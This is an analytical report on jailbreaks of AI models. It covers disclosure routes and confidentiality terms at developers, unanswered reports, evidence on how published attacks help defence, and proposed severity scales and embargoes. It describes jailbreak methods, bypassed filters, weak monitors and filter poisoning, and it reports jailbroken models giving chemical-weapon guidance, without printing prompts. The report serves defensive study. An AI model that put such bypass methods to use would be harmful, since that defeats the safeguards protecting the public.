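| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Confidentiality agreement | Publication | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5, unpaid | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
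| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Yes | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No jailbreak programme | No agreed process | No agreed process |
| Meta | Outside its disclosure programme | No jailbreak programme | No agreed process | No agreed process |
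| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | No jailbreak programme | No agreed process | No agreed process |

The most striking contrast is between Anthropic's two programmes. Anyone can use the cyber channel, which Anthropic opened on the bounty platform HackerOne after the Fable 5 suspension, but a person with a jailbreak for biological weapons must first apply, be accepted and sign an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains this difference better than the severity of the risk does. The timing fits their view, although Anthropic also has a better reason for secrecy about weapons than about most software flaws.

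Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that someone outside the weapons bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak to a developer. This is slightly too strong for OpenAI, whose general form for reporting harmful content appears in the FLARE-AI audit. But that form has no process for public disclosure or for coordinating with other companies, and an ordinary content complaint may never reach the people who maintain the safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have needed personal contacts on the right team to get attention for a finding.

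Having contacts at a developer does not guarantee a fix either. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and do not promise to act. The companies also grade bounty submissions themselves, usually against criteria that the finder can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor.

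A company can also welcome reports of AI flaws in general but turn jailbreaks away, as Google and Meta do. Piao and colleagues put both among the nine companies with the most supportive policies, because they explain what they accept, publish guidance and reward reports of some kinds of AI flaw. Researchers therefore can't rely on that ranking to decide where to send a jailbreak.

### Google's case against a jailbreak bounty

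Google says that repairs need long-term work, and it gives two other reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty. Piao and colleagues report that it argues a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI has given a similar reason for excluding model safety problems from its general security bounty, saying that they can't be fixed one at a time like ordinary bugs.

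The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session comes from software security, where the usual victim is another customer or the company itself. The argument is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but weak when someone obtains instructions for a weapon, because the potential victims are not using the product.

The feasibility argument is stronger, at least against paying for each jailbreak. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average cost of $278 each. If Google paid $1,000 for each one, a person with the same toolkit could profit by rerunning the search, and Google would be buying minor variations on weaknesses it already knew about. Google could avoid this by paying only for new mechanisms, but would then have to decide what counts as new.

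None of this is a reason to refuse unpaid reports, and Anthropic's cyber channel accepts reports without paying for them. Google's alternative is the feedback system inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but receives no acknowledgement. Google also has a separate form for unlawful content, but does not guarantee that it will act on a submission. Both routes are for reporting individual answers and have no space to explain the method that produced them, which a developer would need to know to block the next attempt.

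### The case for confidentiality

A confidentiality agreement, unlike an informal request for an embargo, gives the company a legal remedy if the finder publishes before a fix. A company may also be more willing to discuss its defences with outsiders who have signed one.

The case for secrecy is stronger for weapons-related jailbreaks because an answer that someone has already extracted stays dangerous after the model is fixed. That is a reason to keep transcripts secret indefinitely. Fixes are also partial, so a detailed description of the technique still helps people look for wording that gets through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept some of this, since they would let agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts.

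They object to how much else the agreements cover. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "even resolved" jailbreaks without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers findings and communications as well as prompts and answers. Participants therefore can't even say in general terms that a jailbreak existed and how long it took to fix, although neither fact would help an attacker much. Publishing these facts would let outsiders measure fix times, which they currently have almost no way to do.

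Confidentiality has a more serious effect on other developers. Suppose a finder reports a universal jailbreak to OpenAI that also works on Claude and Gemini. The agreement does not clearly allow the finder to tell Anthropic or Google. OpenAI could pass the report on through the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, which covers all three companies, but outsiders can't see how often members use it. If nobody shares the report, confidentiality keeps the jailbreak working on Claude and Gemini for longer.

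### Reports that went unanswered

The audits examined written policies and forms. Nobody has sent a standard set of jailbreak reports to every developer to see which ones reply, so the only evidence on replies comes from individual cases.

Barton-Cooper writes that in October 2025 he emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. He included screenshots of several dangerous answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon. By August 2026, he had received only an automated response. The company may have acted on the report without replying, but FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 in summer 2026 showed that later models were still easy to break.

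He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who documents its model's risks creates a record that could help someone prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence. A neglected inbox is a simpler explanation, especially since even an unanswered email is a record that the company received a warning.

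Anthropic has also drawn complaints. According to an unofficial copy of a Verge article at thevergetoday.pages.dev, the security company Mindgard reported a jailbreak of Claude to Anthropic's user safety team in mid-April and received a form letter about a banned account, with a link for appeals. Mindgard says it had followed Anthropic's disclosure policy, so evidently a report sent to the correct address can still be routed to the wrong process.

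The latest complaint appears in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from 5 December that relays the account of a researcher who worked with members of CERT/CC's parent institute. The researcher described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing in November, the researcher tried one of them again and found the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer further reports.

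That jailbreak has the same name as one in the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) advisory *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). If they are the same, the technique worked on Claude about 20 months after CERT/CC first notified Anthropic. The account is second-hand and rests on the researcher's own tests. "Resolved" may also have been accurate when Anthropic wrote it, because a fix to one version of Claude does not necessarily carry over to the next. In that case, the failure was that nobody retested the old jailbreak on the new model, though retesting old bugs is routine in software development.

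The 2025 advisory is more useful than any single complaint because it gives dates and responses for every company CERT/CC contacted. It covers two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on services from at least seven developers. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days' notice, slightly more than CERT/CC's traditional 45, while X had only 17.

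Only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek, had a statement on the page. It thanked the reporter but called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's design, and the page lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first technique. CERT/CC listed the status of the other six as unknown and said it had not received statements from them. But elsewhere on the page, it said that various vendors had made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, so some companies may have fixed the problem without sending a formal response. CERT/CC also rated the two jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, which gave companies less reason to hurry.

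These cases don't support a ranking of developers. Mindgard chose to test Claude partly because Anthropic presents itself as careful about safety. A company with that reputation and more reporting routes will probably receive more reports, and so more complaints. Meta and Google may attract fewer complaints because few people try to report jailbreaks to them.

### Sending one report to several recipients

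FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is meant to spare finders from contacting each recipient separately. The user first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. For a jailbreak, the form then asks about malicious use. If the flaw involves abuse material, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.

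FLARE-AI requires users to fill in only six fields, though they can complete up to 30. It then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format. Users can download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing, or they can have FLARE-AI send it to their choice of dozens of developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinators. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, and delivers it by email or directly to the recipient's computer system.

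According to Carnegie Mellon University, one of its engineers linked FLARE-AI to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws with the affected companies. A jailbreak report can therefore enter a process that already has case managers, deadlines and a way to contact several vendors at once. As the 2025 advisory shows, however, CERT/CC cannot force a company to reply to its notice.

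FLARE-AI's connections to developers are less certain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave advice on the design, and Longpre and colleagues write that several of the organisations involved have committed to integrating with the system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it depends on developers choosing to take part. If a developer only provides an email address, FLARE-AI saves the finder from looking it up but does not ensure that anyone reads the message. Barton-Cooper received an automated response from the address SpaceXAI publishes for model problems.

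Security researchers tested early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues changed confusing terms and added missing options as a result. They did not measure whether people report more flaws with the tool or developers fix them sooner, and leave both questions to later research.

Sending a report to more recipients also raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the fix, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five recipients and 26% with 30. Some of the available recipients are incident databases, which exist to make problems public. A person with a serious unfixed jailbreak would do better to send the report to the affected developers and CERT/CC first, and to the databases later. Longpre and colleagues recognise that people could abuse the distribution system without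 proper access controls, and they avoided storing reports centrally so that attackers would have no single collection to steal.

### Whether poor routes lead to public posting

A bad reporting process might encourage people to post jailbreaks publicly. Someone who reports a jailbreak privately may spend hours on forms, risk admitting that they broke the usage rules, and receive neither an answer nor permission to discuss the work. Posting on X takes a few minutes and brings immediate credit. It may also get a faster response, since a company can ignore an email more easily than a widely shared screenshot.

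Several people who work on disclosure believe this is happening. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* blames the disjointed reporting system for the many jailbreaks that end up on social media. The article gives the view of FLARE-AI's own developers, so it does not independently confirm what Longpre and colleagues wrote. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise say many finders post on X rather than accept a restrictive agreement. None of these sources includes a count of public posts or a survey of the people who made them.

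The nearest thing to direct testimony comes from a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, about OpenAI's biological-weapons bounty for GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that most reactions were critical. One user with a close interest in the subject wrote that signing a confidentiality agreement in this area was "a lot to ask". Such comments suggest that the terms put some capable people off the programme. They don't show what those people did instead, and some may have worked on something else.

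A better reporting form might win over researchers who want a flaw fixed, but many people who find jailbreaks would still have reasons to avoid the developer, however much reporting improved. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes people who hoard new jailbreaks so that AI companies cannot close the loophole before they use it. The secretive Discord users in Shen and colleagues' study did the same. Others, like Trim, want to build a reputation.

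Habit also seems to keep academic researchers from reporting jailbreaks. In Happe and Cito's audit, none of the nine hacking-agent papers that bypassed safeguards mentioned telling the provider. If poor reporting channels were the main reason, some researchers would probably have described a failed attempt to report, since that would make their decision to publish easier to defend. Their silence suggests that many did not consider a jailbreak something to report, perhaps because so few companies treat it as one.

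Anthropic's decision to open one channel and keep the other closed creates a way to test the effect. Researchers could record the share of jailbreaks that first appeared in public, for cyber and for weapons, before and after the cyber channel opened. The estimated effect would be

effect = (C₁ − C₀) − (W₁ − W₀)

where C is the share for cyber jailbreaks, W is the share for weapons-related ones, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after. Suppose, for illustration, that the cyber share fell from 60% to 40% while the weapons share fell from 60% to 55%. The open channel would then account for a fall of 15 percentage points, and the other five would reflect changes that affected both fields.

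The calculation assumes that the two shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful because the suspension of Fable 5 made cyber jailbreaks in particular more politically sensitive just before the channel opened. Fable 5 had also been public only briefly by then, so the earlier figures would have to come from older Claude models. Only Anthropic knows how many private reports it receives in each field, so outsiders could not calculate the shares unless it published those numbers.

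## What open research has done for defence

Researchers often justify publishing jailbreaks by saying that it makes models safer. Developers can use a published attack to improve their safeguards, and outsiders can use it to test developers' claims about those safeguards. A private report can lead to the same improvements, but it does not let outsiders test the claims.

### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

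Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender can learn from a single successful jailbreak. They gave a language model one example of each of six published strategies and had it write up to 1,000 similar prompts per strategy. They then used these prompts to retrain the filter that screens requests before they reach the main model.

The retrained filter cut the success rate of new prompts using the same strategies by 99.6%. For altered versions of the strategies, which the filter had not seen, the cut was 93.6%. When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when they added the machine-written examples. The filter blocked few additional harmless requests, although Peng and colleagues think it may have partly adapted to the particular set they used.

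These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument, against Google, that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few. But Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker would study the new filter and adapt to it. They accept that attackers who know about the method may get around it, and it may not be enough where a single answer can cause great harm. Retraining is also only part of a fix. Anthropic's new filter for the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June 2026 took about 19 days.

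The method needs only one example, so the experiment is a better argument for getting jailbreaks to developers quickly than for publishing them.

Developers need a source for that example, and their own monitoring may miss it. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested a monitor that combines users' prompts with known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers. The monitor caught only 4.1% of jailbreaks that produced harmful output, at a false alarm rate of 1%. However, it was better than a regularly retrained detector at spotting kinds of jailbreak missing from the training data.

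Some newer defences collect examples of attacks automatically. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for jailbreak prompts, papers and community write-ups, then adds them to the material its filters consult. In tests with ten attack strategies and more than 1,400 harmful queries, it detected 93.9% of attacks. That score covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the papers contributed. *DARWIN* (2026) instead trained a filter on attacks that its own software kept generating, and the filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks. The scores come from different tests, but *DARWIN*'s result suggests that defenders can produce many useful examples without waiting for someone to publish them.

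Retraining a filter on other people's jailbreaks also carries a risk. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes how an attacker who tampers with a small fraction of the training examples can plant a hidden flaw in the filter. A defence that gathers examples from the open web is probably more exposed to this than one that uses reports a person has checked.

### How long experts need to break a model

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards for several leading developers and measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The table combines figures from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's attack team.

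| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems that came out six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier system) | Over 7 hours (later system) |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The roughly 40-fold increase in the first row is the most encouraging figure. The experts also had to develop a new technique to break the later system, while a publicly known one had been enough to break the earlier system. We would expect this if developers were using published attacks to improve their defences, though a broad new safeguard could have stopped the old technique without anyone having studied it.

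Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and AISI does not say whether the same company made both. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". His team also keeps developing more sophisticated attacks, so the times may understate how much the safeguards improved.

AISI attributes the progress to extra safety training, real-time monitoring and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. Smarter models do not seem to be the main cause. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a test of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Progress has been slower for open-weight models, which Davies' team found about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

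By the time of that report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Its team has since broken the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The security company Penligent says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. These results are for cyber safeguards, so they can't be used to extend the biology comparison. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but a few hours of expert work is a small obstacle for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

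### Whose findings developers credit

Developers credit outside testers with specific improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses that the two government bodies found in the company's filters. After they reported one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) cites more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI, which led OpenAI to change its products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its filters. CAISI also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

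All of these reports were private, and the testers had help that ordinary researchers do not get. Both companies gave them models with safeguards removed and internal information about how the defences worked. OpenAI also turned off account bans for AISI's testers. The two announcements are therefore good evidence that outside attacks can improve safeguards, but little evidence about the effects of publishing attacks.

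Neither company estimates how much of its progress came from outside, and both do a lot of their own testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. It also tests new models against all the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods, so a single outside report can continue to protect users long after the first fix.

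Published attacks contribute to this private work in ways that are harder to measure. When Anthropic introduced its dedicated jailbreak filters in January 2025, it cited published universal jailbreak strategies that the output filter helps to stop. AISI's experts used a public technique for the jailbreak that took them ten minutes. Automated searches may benefit too, since the agents in *Claudini* performed much worse without a library of earlier methods.

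A clearer example is *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), which describes an automated attack that, according to AISI, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic reproduced the attack, and the paper includes the company's preliminary findings on three changes that might make filters more resistant. Any developer can now try those changes, including companies that would not have received a private report. The researchers withheld detailed findings about weaknesses in safeguards still in use.

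### Checking claims of robustness

Independent researchers have repeatedly shown that defences were weaker than their inventors believed. Peng and colleagues note that outsiders publicly broke a leading defence of 2024 within hours of its release. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, could bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. If the inventors had kept their defences private, other developers might have adopted them without learning how easily they failed.

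These were mostly academic defences. A company's claim that testers found no universal jailbreak in a certain number of hours is harder to overturn, because a later jailbreak doesn't make it false. Independent tests can still find weaknesses that a strong overall result hides. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three other models vote on every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all those that used fixed disguises, but attacks that adapted to the models' answers worked more often than the overall averages suggested.

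Publication also lets customers and regulators compare companies. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the estimated cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four models. Developers at the bottom of such a ranking have little reason to publish the result themselves. AISI's figures don't allow this comparison, because the institute doesn't name the systems whose break times it reports.

### Attack papers that add little

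Researchers can sometimes use existing attacks to disprove a claim that a defence works. In computer vision, where researchers have worked on a similar problem for longer, new defences have often failed against older attacks once somebody tuned the attacks properly. Testing a new defence carefully with old methods may therefore contribute more than inventing another method.

Peng and colleagues' results also suggest that a paper on a slight variation of a known jailbreak has limited defensive value. If a filter trained on one example already stops most altered versions, the developer learns little from seeing another version. An attacker may still benefit if the paper describes one of the few versions that get through.

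*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) observes that most work on new jailbreaks contributes an attack method, but few papers release test prompts for it. Standard benchmarks rarely change, so a filter can score well on them and still fail against newer attacks. Academic incentives probably explain part of the imbalance. A careful test set, or confirmation that an old attack still works, may be harder to publish than a new attack with a memorable name, which counts as an original contribution.

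Releasing more jailbreak test sets would give attackers prompts that work. *JailbreaksOverTime* defends publishing its test set on the grounds that the techniques were already public. That argument doesn't cover new attacks that developers haven't fixed. Researchers could send the prompts for those attacks to developers or to an organisation that runs a benchmark, and publish only the results.

### Publishing results and keeping test items private

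Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results for 78 named models, but Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. Readers can therefore compare models without seeing prompts that work on them. According to the tracker, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

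The company collects attacks through public contests, in which participants do not know which model they are attacking. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. About 26% of participants (1,179) broke at least one model. Success rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across models.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, made almost the opposite choice in the draft described by Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*. The draft uses widely known attacks but does not name the models. It measures how much worse a model performs under attack:

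resilience gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

The gap between a model's safety on ordinary requests and its safety under attack can mislead if readers see it alone. Suppose one model gives safe answers to 95% of ordinary requests and 75% under attack, while another falls from 70% to 60%. The second model has the smaller gap, 10 points against 20, but is less safe in both conditions. Goel and colleagues therefore report a grade for each condition as well as the difference.

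The next table compares what each project makes public.

| Project | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | Methods and results for named models | Test items |
| Goel and colleagues' draft benchmark | Methods, known attack types and anonymous results | Names of the models |
| AISI's break times | Times by field and type of access | Names of the systems and details of the jailbreaks |
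| *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* | The attack method and possible defences | Detailed weaknesses of safeguards in use |

Gray Swan's approach is the most useful of these to someone choosing a model, but outsiders can't rerun the tests and must trust the company to write fair items and grade them correctly. MLCommons' draft is easier to reproduce, but it covers only open-weight models, so it can't be used to check companies' claims about hosted ones. A benchmark that uses only well-known attacks may also make a model look safer than it is if its developer has blocked those particular attacks.

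MLCommons' older safety benchmark reduces that problem by giving developers a practice set and hiding a separate official set. Hiding everything would slow honest testing. Anthropic found that its outside testers worked much more efficiently when it gave them sample questions and the grading rules. A benchmark operator could give approved testers the same help without publishing the official questions.

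### The campaign for a safe harbour

Independent testing of a hosted model requires an account, which the developer can close. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to offer a safe harbour for research into any flaw in their systems, not just conventional security flaws. An open letter supported their proposal the same year.

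The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It keeps most of these cases anonymous. In the one it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could plagiarise existing work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

They argue that such cases lead other researchers to delay projects, choose less sensitive problems or share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that these discussions left out people who had decided against doing safety research, and so may have missed the strongest deterrent effects. People who join a campaign may also have had worse experiences than most. The evidence shows that suspensions happened and that some researchers worried about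 them, but not how much research was lost.

The legal risk is less well documented. Longpre and colleagues identify US computer-crime and copyright laws that developers could use against researchers, and note that companies have used such laws against security researchers in other fields. For AI, they cite OpenAI's allegation, during its copyright dispute with the New York Times, that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking. The newspaper was suing OpenAI, so the allegation is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an academic who reported a jailbreak.

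The campaign had at least one direct effect. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. Safe harbours are now common in policies that mention AI flaws. However, Piao and colleagues' audit showed that most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks is a more relevant improvement, but it covers only that field.

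Contests give people another permitted way to attack models. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. But the organiser chooses the targets and tasks, so a contest can't replace research into questions that nobody has thought to ask or that a company would rather avoid. Longpre and colleagues wanted universities and non-profit organisations to decide which researchers get access, partly to stop companies from favouring friendly researchers.

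Their proposal would require researchers to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A developer could therefore offer a safe harbour and still insist on an embargo.

### Separating publication from private reports

Every developer can read the same attack papers, yet AISI's experts needed ten times as long to break some recent models as others. Within one model, biological safeguards took about 30 times as long to break as safeguards against other harmful requests. Publication alone cannot explain differences that large. A paper may help a developer improve its safeguards, but only if the developer spends the money and effort to act on it.

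Publicity might encourage that effort. Arora's group found that public disclosure made software vendors release patches faster, but no comparable estimate exists for jailbreaks. The companies' own accounts mostly describe private reports, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of publicity.

Gray Swan's contests could help researchers compare how much models improve against published and unpublished attacks. Participants in the November contest alone broke models 157,308 times. Researchers could choose published attacks and unpublished contest attacks that worked equally well on an older model, then try both groups on its successor. If both groups had a 60% success rate on the older model, and the published attacks fell to 10% on the successor while the unpublished ones fell to 25%, the 15-point difference would be a first estimate of how much publication had helped defence.

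The estimate would be too low if Gray Swan had passed the contest attacks to the developer, who could then have fixed those as well, and too high if the published attacks were easier to block. Researchers would also need to know when the developer first learned of each published attack. If the people who found it had reported it privately months before the paper appeared, the fix should not be credited to the paper.

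## Proposed disclosure rules and how they hold up

A developer who receives a jailbreak report must decide how urgently to respond, and the finder must decide what to publish and when. Both need a measure of how dangerous the jailbreak is. Anthropic and US officials had no shared measure in June 2026, and several organisations have proposed one since. Others have proposed rules for who hears of a jailbreak first, how long it stays secret and how much detail is eventually published.

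### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with industry partners after the suspension of Fable 5. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported its publication on 3 July. As Anthropic describes it, a grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
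- Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the recipe into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the recipe.

The grader adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the grader can raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed one, but cannot lower it.

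Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

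By this reasoning, the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June might also be CJS-0. Anthropic found that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, so the capability gain from that output would be zero. But officials were worried about what a bypass might produce on harder targets. The scale would have narrowed the dispute to that question, but a grader could score it only after someone ran the tests.

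### How publicity changes the score

A public technique gets full marks for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. Posting a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity level even though the technique and the model stay the same. This makes sense if severity measures the risk to the public, since more people can misuse a technique once it is posted.

It also counts a technique's spread as part of its severity, up to a maximum. A preprint reaches that maximum because it is public, whether 40 people have read it or a popular podcast has described it to 400,000. Aggregation could raise the score of a technique posted somewhere obscure online, but not of one in an ordinary preprint.

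CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a rival scale that can capture more of this difference. Its "diffusion" axis measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. It ranges from a single sophisticated team, through moderately capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique and then an openly published prompt. A code release or a summary that brings a technique to new readers could raise the score. The other three axes are universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and "depth", which is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model does on its own.

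Counting publicity in a jailbreak's grade also gives finders and developers awkward incentives. A finder who thinks a developer has graded a jailbreak too low can raise the grade by posting it, while a developer can keep the grade low by keeping the finder quiet. A grader could reduce both problems by reporting two grades, one for the jailbreak as it stands and one for the jailbreak if it became public. The difference would show how much the grade depends on secrecy.

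Anthropic's draft is unclear about techniques that are secret but easy to find. A technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Amazon's researchers found theirs in at most a couple of days and reported it privately. A grader who emphasised the private report would score it much lower than one who emphasised the quick discovery.

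### A formula without publicity

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, ranks submissions with a formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. 0DIN caps these counts at five vendors and 31 models. RT, or retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

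Take an invented jailbreak that works on two of five vendors, six of 30 models and four of five subjects, with an average answer quality of 70%. Its score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 5.8

The score is 5.8 whether the finder reports the jailbreak only to 0DIN or posts it on X. 0DIN's *JEF framework expansion* describes using the score to sort hundreds of submissions a month. Ignoring publication suits a bounty program, because a company that pays for jailbreaks wouldn't want finders to raise a score by leaking their work, but it makes the score less useful for deciding how quickly to respond.

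The formula also gives breadth a lot of weight. A jailbreak that works on every tested model and every subject scores 7.9 with answers of only 30% quality, while one that gets perfect answers on every subject from a single model scores about 6.5, however capable that model is. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a detailed answer counts the same even if the information is already in a textbook. In calculating RT, 0DIN gives copying a passage from a Harry Potter novel the same weight as producing content about a nerve agent.

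### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws. He names three criteria, capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three CJS axes, but he doesn't mention discoverability. A journalist's short list is weak evidence that the Forum left it out, but if it did, a secret jailbreak and a widely known one could get the same rating.

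| Scale | What the jailbreak gives an attacker | How widely it works | Effort or depth | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJS draft | Gain over existing tools | Number of targets and tasks | Effort to turn the recipe into an attack | Ease of getting the recipe |
| CNAS | Danger of the unlocked content | One prompt to several fields | Single exchange to long autonomous task | Number of people who can obtain or reproduce it |
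| 0DIN | Quality of answers | Vendors, models and subjects | None | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, according to Ferreira | Capability gains | Scope | Ease of deployment | Not named |

Experience with CVSS suggests recording publicity separately, even if a severity score leaves it out. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, recounts how organisations used CVSS for years to decide what to patch first, although CVSS does not measure whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. A later system, EPSS, estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited within 30 days. Organisations that use it can cover the same amount of risk with about an eighth of the work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks could draw on forum posts, feed coverage and code releases, and a developer could combine it with the severity score.

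### Embargoes and notice to other developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all affected developers to be told about a jailbreak at the same time, under an embargo that allows a reasonable time for a fix. They don't propose a number of days. The usual limit for software is 45 to 90 days, but a shorter one is easier to defend for hosted models because users don't have to install the fix.

When an embargo starts and ends matters as much as its length. It should start when the developer receives the report, because if it starts when the developer accepts the report as valid, a slow review extends it. It should end early if the technique becomes public, since after that it keeps information only from the people who obey it.

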